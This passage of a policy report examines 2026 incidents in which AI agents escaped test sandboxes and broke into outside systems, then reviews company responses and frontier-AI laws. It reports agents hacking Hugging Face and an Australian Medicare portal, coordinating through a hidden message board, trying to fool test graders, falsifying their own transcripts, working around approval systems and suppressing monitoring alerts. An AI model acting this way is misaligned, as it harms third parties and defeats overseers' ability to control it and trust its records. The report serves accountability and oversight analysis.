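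A record of disagreements between companies and their safety staff would be even more useful. Suppose two companies publish equally good frameworks, and the safety staff at each recommend ten delays in a year. One company accepts eight and the other accepts one. Their transparency scores could be identical, although the first company keeps its promises far better. The record would also have to include how much each delay would hurt the business, because a company might accept only the least harmful ones.

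To find out whether promises change behaviour, researchers would have to compare how companies acted before and after signing with how similar companies acted without signing, such as Mistral and xAI, which did not sign the 2023 White House commitments. The comparison would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, and it would need internal records from before 2023. As a simpler start, Wang and colleagues suggest that every company report, six months after making a commitment, what it has done to keep each part of it and what it would have done anyway. An outside evaluator would then have to check those answers against the company's records.

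## What the incidents of 2026 show about internal safety work

To know how a company behaves when its safety work fails, outsiders need to see its alerts and what its staff did about them. Companies rarely publish such records, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. METR investigated one attack, and a committee of the Australian parliament questioned OpenAI about another.

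None of the agents was working for a customer. The companies were testing or training them, often without the safeguards that customers' models have.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off its usual cybersecurity filters because they would have hidden what the models could do, so it relied on a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, took part in the attack, and the prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and never intended to release it.

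OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and dealt with the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the incident response did not yet realise how important the message board was.

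Agents reached the public internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitor detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI models were probably involved, and it told the public a day later.

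Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to fool the software that marked the test. They had already worked out the secret codes that would prove success, but they assumed the software would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

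The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false passages, all of them small. This is a problem for any supervision scheme, since monitors and auditors depend on those records.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates their investigation could cover and could redact non-public information, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents' behavior but has to rely on OpenAI's account of how its staff acted.

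Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI's timeline supports this. The monitor raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who investigated it let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If staff had applied that rule in June, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the attack.

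OpenAI also says that its current system for reading models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had similar monitoring in July but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI said in August that it had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered riskier. That was a reasonable guess before the agents got out, but it left a cybersecurity test with fewer checks than ordinary coding work.

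Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, saying the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". It was mapping what it could do. Hugging Face still had to investigate a break-in and replace stolen credentials.

### The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April.

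In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. Irregular, the laboratory that also tested Astra, had built the environments. Anthropic stated in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

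Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. At first it could reach only two of the three, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Properly checking the internet connection before the tests would probably have prevented all of these break-ins.

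Anthropic's first review also missed some records, including those of a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found them in August, about seven months after the break-in, because it was assembling records for an outside review by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' alignment. After rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 continued its attack when Anthropic added clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of a similar test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80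 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

Anthropic now uses software that blocks an agent if it tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also asks outside testers to verify that their environments are sealed before testing starts. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

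On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, reported that the same model, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

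The agent's task was to find information online, so OpenAI could not keep it off the internet. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which left the model's own restraint and whatever monitoring the company had in place.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, and had logged it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell the agency, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

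OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company should have given partial information sooner, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

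OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. Shortly before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case.

### The escape in September

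OpenAI tightened its test environments after July, but on 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and says it contained the incident. AP reported the pause within about a week. The sealed environment had failed again, but OpenAI reacted much faster than in June, and no outside victim appears in accounts of the incident.

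During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by setting teams of agents to break out of the restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying no route remained.

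On 23 October OpenAI published its findings in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

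### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Both companies interrupted work they badly wanted to do. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the two-week pause in the table.

| Company | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | From 23 July; internal tests paused briefly, and outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
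| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some were still off on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and use of the prototype and models derived from it | From 25 July, with no end date in OpenAI's August report |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

Anthropic wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this began in April and was not a response to the July incidents.

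The April freeze is better evidence for self-governance than the summer pauses, because Anthropic began it before it knew its models had harmed anyone outside the company. Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic suspects this work prevented worse incidents. It also found that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings.

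OpenAI had also acted on internal warnings. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents that included the model working around an approval system. It rebuilt the safeguards to follow a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each action alone.

Most of the other pauses followed harm to outsiders, and the companies decided for themselves when to restart. The pauses were short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A short pause can be enough to fix a known fault, but the September escape shows that OpenAI had not found all the faults.

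### Which legal remedies would have applied

Rules that a sale or release triggers would have missed much of what went wrong.

| Incident | Lawsuit by a victim | State reporting duty | Pre-release review | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Negligence claim possible | Doubtful, with no deaths or injuries | No release planned for the prototype | Could have questioned the response to the June and July alerts |
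| Anthropic's four break-ins | Possible once the victims knew | Doubtful for the same reason | They happened during tests of this kind | Could have found the open internet connection |
| Medicare portal | Possible, but the known damage was small | Doubtful, and a state report would not have gone to Australia | The model was unreleased | Could have examined how OpenAI monitored its tests |
| September escape | No known victim | Doubtful | The model was still in training | Could have checked the configuration |

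#### Lawsuits

A victim cannot sue over a break-in it has not noticed. Hugging Face had noticed its break-in, and OpenAI's disclosure identified the source. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached learned of theirs only because the AI companies told them. Larger damages would give companies more reason to secure their tests, but might also discourage them from searching old records for victims.

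A court would also base compensation on the harm an agent had done, so it might award very little for a near miss. The Medicare agent was looking for statistics, but if it had been looking for patients' records on a badly protected system, the same weak monitoring could have allowed far more harm. Product law adds little for models that nobody had bought.

An Australian government taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, according to ITPro. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in Australia, but hacking laws usually require a person to have intended the access, and OpenAI says it did not intend this.

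#### Reporting duties

A deadline for reporting incidents would have helped most in the Medicare case. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, like the one New York's new law will set for incidents it covers, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Services Australia. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident, since a company cannot report something it has not found. It would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which OpenAI told on the day it made the connection.

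The American state laws are a poor fit for these cases because they set a high threshold for harm and direct reports to state officials, who may be far from the victim. But a clear rule could help a company that wants to behave well. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions" and should have consulted more people. He said the company would support mandatory disclosure.

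Whoever receives a report also has to be ready to act on it. Australian officials rated the breach as low in impact, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI's email. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. A reporting law would need to specify who receives the report, who tells the victims and when the public should know.

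#### The gap for unreleased models

The American government's voluntary review is for models due to be released to outside users, and OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released. The European Union's duties apply when a company puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that stays in the laboratory either.

California's law is a partial exception. It applies to companies that train frontier models and requires the largest to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act, which would require tests before internal use, would come closest to filling the gap.

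Extending compulsory review to earlier stages would create another problem, because the tests themselves can cause harm. Anthropic's break-ins happened while it was testing models with an outside partner, and Britain's institute had an incident in its own test. A law that required more tests for dangerous capabilities would also need rules for the places where evaluators run the tests.

#### Audits and investigations

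An external audit of the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would have had the best chance of catching these faults. A competent auditor could have asked Anthropic and Irregular to prove that the test environments were sealed. At OpenAI, an auditor who read the incident log in early July could have asked why the tests were about to resume. But an annual visit would probably have come at the wrong time, and an auditor who saw only a sample of the records could have missed a few bad runs among more than 100,000.

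METR has also called for independent investigations after serious incidents, The Decoder reports. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training had caused the misbehaviour, and whether the planned changes would fix the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its people had six days at OpenAI, while Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks for the investigation of its four break-ins. No law required either company to let investigators in.

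### Did the companies' controls work?

The companies did a good deal that counts in their favour. Anthropic told organisations about intrusions they had not noticed, and later withdrew an explanation that had made its models look better. OpenAI published a timeline that included its staff's mistakes. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records and had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have investigated less thoroughly.

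But the controls were meant to keep agents off other people's computers, and in July they failed even after several warnings. Outsiders then had to investigate and repair the damage. Much of the later searching also began because one intrusion became public. Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI identified its own agents as the source, Anthropic checked its tests in response, and OpenAI's wider review found the Medicare breach. Without the first discovery, Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed in the companies' records for much longer.

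In these incidents, the companies were better at fixing faults than at preventing them. They corrected faults quickly once they accepted that something serious had happened, but they were slow to look for problems, and OpenAI was also slow to recognise them. Detection was faster in the September case, which suggests that the changes had some effect.

### Incidents that nobody has counted

These cases cannot show how common such failures are, because outsiders can count only the incidents that somebody has found and disclosed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly noted that July's two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. A company that has never searched its records will have nothing to disclose, and may therefore look safer than OpenAI or Anthropic.

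Even the figures from a large search are hard to interpret. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the review missed the January break-in, and counting runs does not measure the damage they did, since one run put malicious software on 15 systems.

The known cases may also be unusual, because a break-in can leave traces on computers outside the company as well as in the company's records. An agent that falsified a safety test might leave evidence only in the company's own records, which it could also have altered.

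At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. This is better evidence than the lack of a report from a company that has not looked, but it depends on Anthropic's own search. A reporting duty would help little unless the law also required companies to keep and search records of what their agents do, and an auditor checked that they had.

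## What binding rules have done where they are in force

Binding rules on frontier models have applied in Europe since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. That is long enough to see how companies and officials use the rules, but not whether the rules have prevented a disaster. California has produced more evidence so far, partly because its attorney general took OpenAI to court in November.

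### How California made promises enforceable

S.B. 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An early version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

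Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, carry out and comply with a safety framework. The duty to comply makes the framework's promises legally binding. Suppose a company's framework says it will test every model with advanced hacking skills for deception before release. If the company skipped that test in 2025, outsiders could complain that it had broken its word. Since January 2026, the attorney general has been able to seek a penalty without proving that the model hurt anyone or that the test was a good one. The company chooses the tests in its framework, so the state does not need to know which tests are best.

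This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can revise its framework, though it must review the document every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to National Law Review. A cautious lawyer might advise replacing "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate". The law could therefore make frameworks more reliable but less demanding.

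The law also requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Google faced no such deadline when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety tests. Deployment does not include giving people access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still try to put off the report by calling an early version experimental. That would be harder to defend if anyone could use that version.

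Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The definition is narrow, because an incident generally has to involve injury, death or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The exception is a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls outside testing, in a way that significantly increases the risk of catastrophe.

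Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents can report serious dangers, or violations of the law, to the attorney general or federal regulators without retaliation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But most engineers' jobs do not involve assessing or managing that risk, and a whistleblower who wins in court can get an injunction and legal fees but no damages. The law may also offer little help to an employee who loses a job for speaking too freely to an evaluator from METR, because METR is not a regulator.

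Only the attorney general can enforce the law's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to pay at most $200,000 per violation, less than the price of the cheapest audit Brundage and colleagues describe. Multiple violations could increase the total, and a company would also dislike the publicity, but the fine alone is a weak reason to delay a valuable model.

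### What the first year produced

Supporters of S.B. 53 did not expect it to make models safe by itself. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, developed the idea in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that governments that regulate too early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. S.B. 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety work, requires them to disclose it, and gives officials some power to check it. If this works, lawmakers will have better information when they write later laws.

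By that standard, the first year has produced less than it might have. The public can read the companies' frameworks and model reports, but incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the legislature's summary of *SB 53*. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual figures on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Until then, outsiders cannot use state records to check whether a company reported something it should have.

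In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This comes closer to the law's definition of an incident than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agents were doing real work. Even so, the law would require OpenAI to report it only if the agents had acted deceptively and significantly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

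#### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under the law in February 2026. It said that OpenAI had released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the extra safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework called for. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the framework called for the safeguards at that level in case the model deceived its operators or sabotaged safety research.

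OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined this level of hacking skill with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company acknowledged that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

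That conclusion is open to question. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks", though a person can steer it as it works and the phrase may not mean long-range autonomy. The broader problem is that OpenAI wrote the rule, found it ambiguous and then decided what it meant in the document released with the model. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Doing the same with safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

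The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times during the year. One of the simpler allegations concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. In it the company said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

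OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular laws. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not cover loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, which readers of a system card cannot check. The attorney general can demand the records, so this allegation should be fairly easy to settle.

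California's law is limited because a company can make a modest promise in the document that the state enforces and a more ambitious one in a document that it can rewrite freely. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

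#### California against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. On 29 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company 48 days later.

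The attack itself fell outside S.B. 53's reporting duty. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Bonta instead relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and on the long-standing doctrine of public nuisance. He alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

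These older laws may allow much stronger remedies than a $1 million fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. It also says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

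The investigation has already produced a figure that the public did not have. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Bonta also says the company answered his subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions, so he does not know how many other incidents there were. No court has yet tested his account.

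Private groups cannot enforce S.B. 53, but they can try suing under the Unfair Competition Law. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups.

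### Europe's rules on models

The European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws.

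The Act states these duties briefly, so a company could not easily tell how much testing would be enough. Independent experts consulted companies, researchers and campaign groups, then drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details. The Commission published it in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code and following it, or it can satisfy the Commission in some other way.

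For the most capable models, the Code requires a company to write a safety framework, set risk tiers, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that a model is similar to one already known to be safe or that it could not find anyone qualified. It must report the most urgent incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to the AI Office within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five. California's law might not require the company to report the same breach if nobody was hurt.

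OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, whereas under a purely voluntary scheme its refusal would have freed it from the duties.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine companies that broke the model rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can now also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

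These powers are only four months old, and European cases are slow. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X under its law on online platforms, and it imposed its first fine two years later. An AI company might release several generations of models in that time. The Commission can ask for information sooner, and a company that has to explain a weak safety report to officials may improve it without being fined.

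Europe has postponed another part of the Act. Companies that make or use AI for purposes such as hiring, education and credit were due to meet its "high-risk" requirements in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to December 2027 and set a date of August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. The duties on models kept their original timetable, partly because most of the equivalent work had already been done in the Code.

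### New York and Illinois

Other states have already used California's law as a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the New York and Illinois laws, all three of which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
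| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Developer says whether it used any | Developer says whether it used any |
| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's RAISE Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so the new office can draw on experience inspecting large companies, but perhaps little experience testing AI. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act, unlike California's law, has no whistleblower protection.

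Illinois went further with S.B. 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Its audits will show whether outsiders find problems that companies' own reports leave out. Comparisons between Illinois and the other two states will be imperfect, because the same developers operate in all three. An audit required by Illinois could improve a model that Californians also use, and observers might then credit California's law for the improvement.

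### What changed on paper

Most large developers had frameworks before any law required them, so the fact that a company has one in 2026 is little evidence that the laws worked. A good estimate of the laws' effect would have to compare what companies wrote before and after the laws took effect, and allow for what they would have written anyway.

OpenAI's two frameworks provide the clearest comparison so far. Its Frontier Governance Framework has the same four categories that companies must assess under Europe's Code, which also calls for risk tiers. So the law seems to have led OpenAI to add at least loss of control to its written plans. But if the Midas Project is right, that addition has not yet changed the reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

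The timing of other changes also suggests that binding rules had an effect, but it is weaker evidence. xAI finished its draft framework in August 2025, the month the European duties began and soon after it signed the Code's safety chapter. But xAI had already promised a framework at Seoul, so the law may only have made it act sooner. Mistral would be a better test, because it made the same promise and had not kept it by the end of 2025. As a signatory of the Code, it must have a framework if it offers a model with systemic risk.

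The fall in Stanford's transparency scores in December 2025 is a poor guide to the laws' effect, because it came only four months after the European duties began and before California's law was in force. A better test would be for Stelling and colleagues to grade the 2026 frameworks against the 65 criteria they used before. If scores rose most on subjects the laws name, such as incident reporting, that would suggest that the laws contributed.

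### What the rules cost

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed S.B. 53, complained that the law would make companies spend "significant time and resources" on hypothetical risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The quoted objection includes no estimate of either.

An earlier European dispute shows why such figures can differ so much. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. He relied on a study for the European Commission that put the extra cost of compliance at up to 17 per cent of the investment in an AI system. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, replied that the 17 per cent applied only to companies that did not already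 meet any of the requirements, and only to the minority of systems that would count as high-risk.

Both sides were discussing rules that Europe has now postponed, not the duties on models, but their disagreement applies to frontier developers too. A company that already tests its models and writes system cards pays only for the extra work, such as lawyers' time, reports to several governments and procedures for handling incidents. So it is hard to argue both that the new laws merely copy existing practice and that they impose a crushing burden.

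The cost of audits is easier to estimate. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000, which is 0.06 to 0.12 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold. A more thorough audit at $1 million would cost 0.2 per cent. These figures leave out staff time and the risk of leaked secrets, but they suggest that any company subject to the law's heavier duties could afford an audit.

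These figures leave out the cost of delay. S.B. 53 requires no official approval before release, so it need not delay a model for long unless the company has skipped work it promised to do. The cost of California's disclosure rules would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of requiring government approval.

### Who does the enforcing

Regulators need people who can tell whether a company's safety report is any good. In February 2026 Bonta's office was building its expertise through a programme called AI Oversight, Accountability and Regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The office's complaint against OpenAI names eight of its lawyers besides Bonta. That may be enough to bring one large case, but the office is also investigating xAI over Grok's sexualised images and enforces much of California's other consumer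 law.

The Commission's AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers, and they work on the whole AI Act, so only some of them can examine a frontier model.

Governments also compete with AI companies for staff. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

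The first year suggests that outsiders can help officials enforce the rules. The Midas Project compared public documents and found the missing risk tiers. Hugging Face detected the attack that prompted Bonta's investigation. Disclosure laws make such scrutiny easier because they require companies to publish information others can check. But a nonprofit cannot read a company's logs, so the office that can demand them still needs someone who understands them.

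### The federal campaign against state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The administration's AI Action Plan then recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them, as CSIS recounts. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to block state AI regulation.

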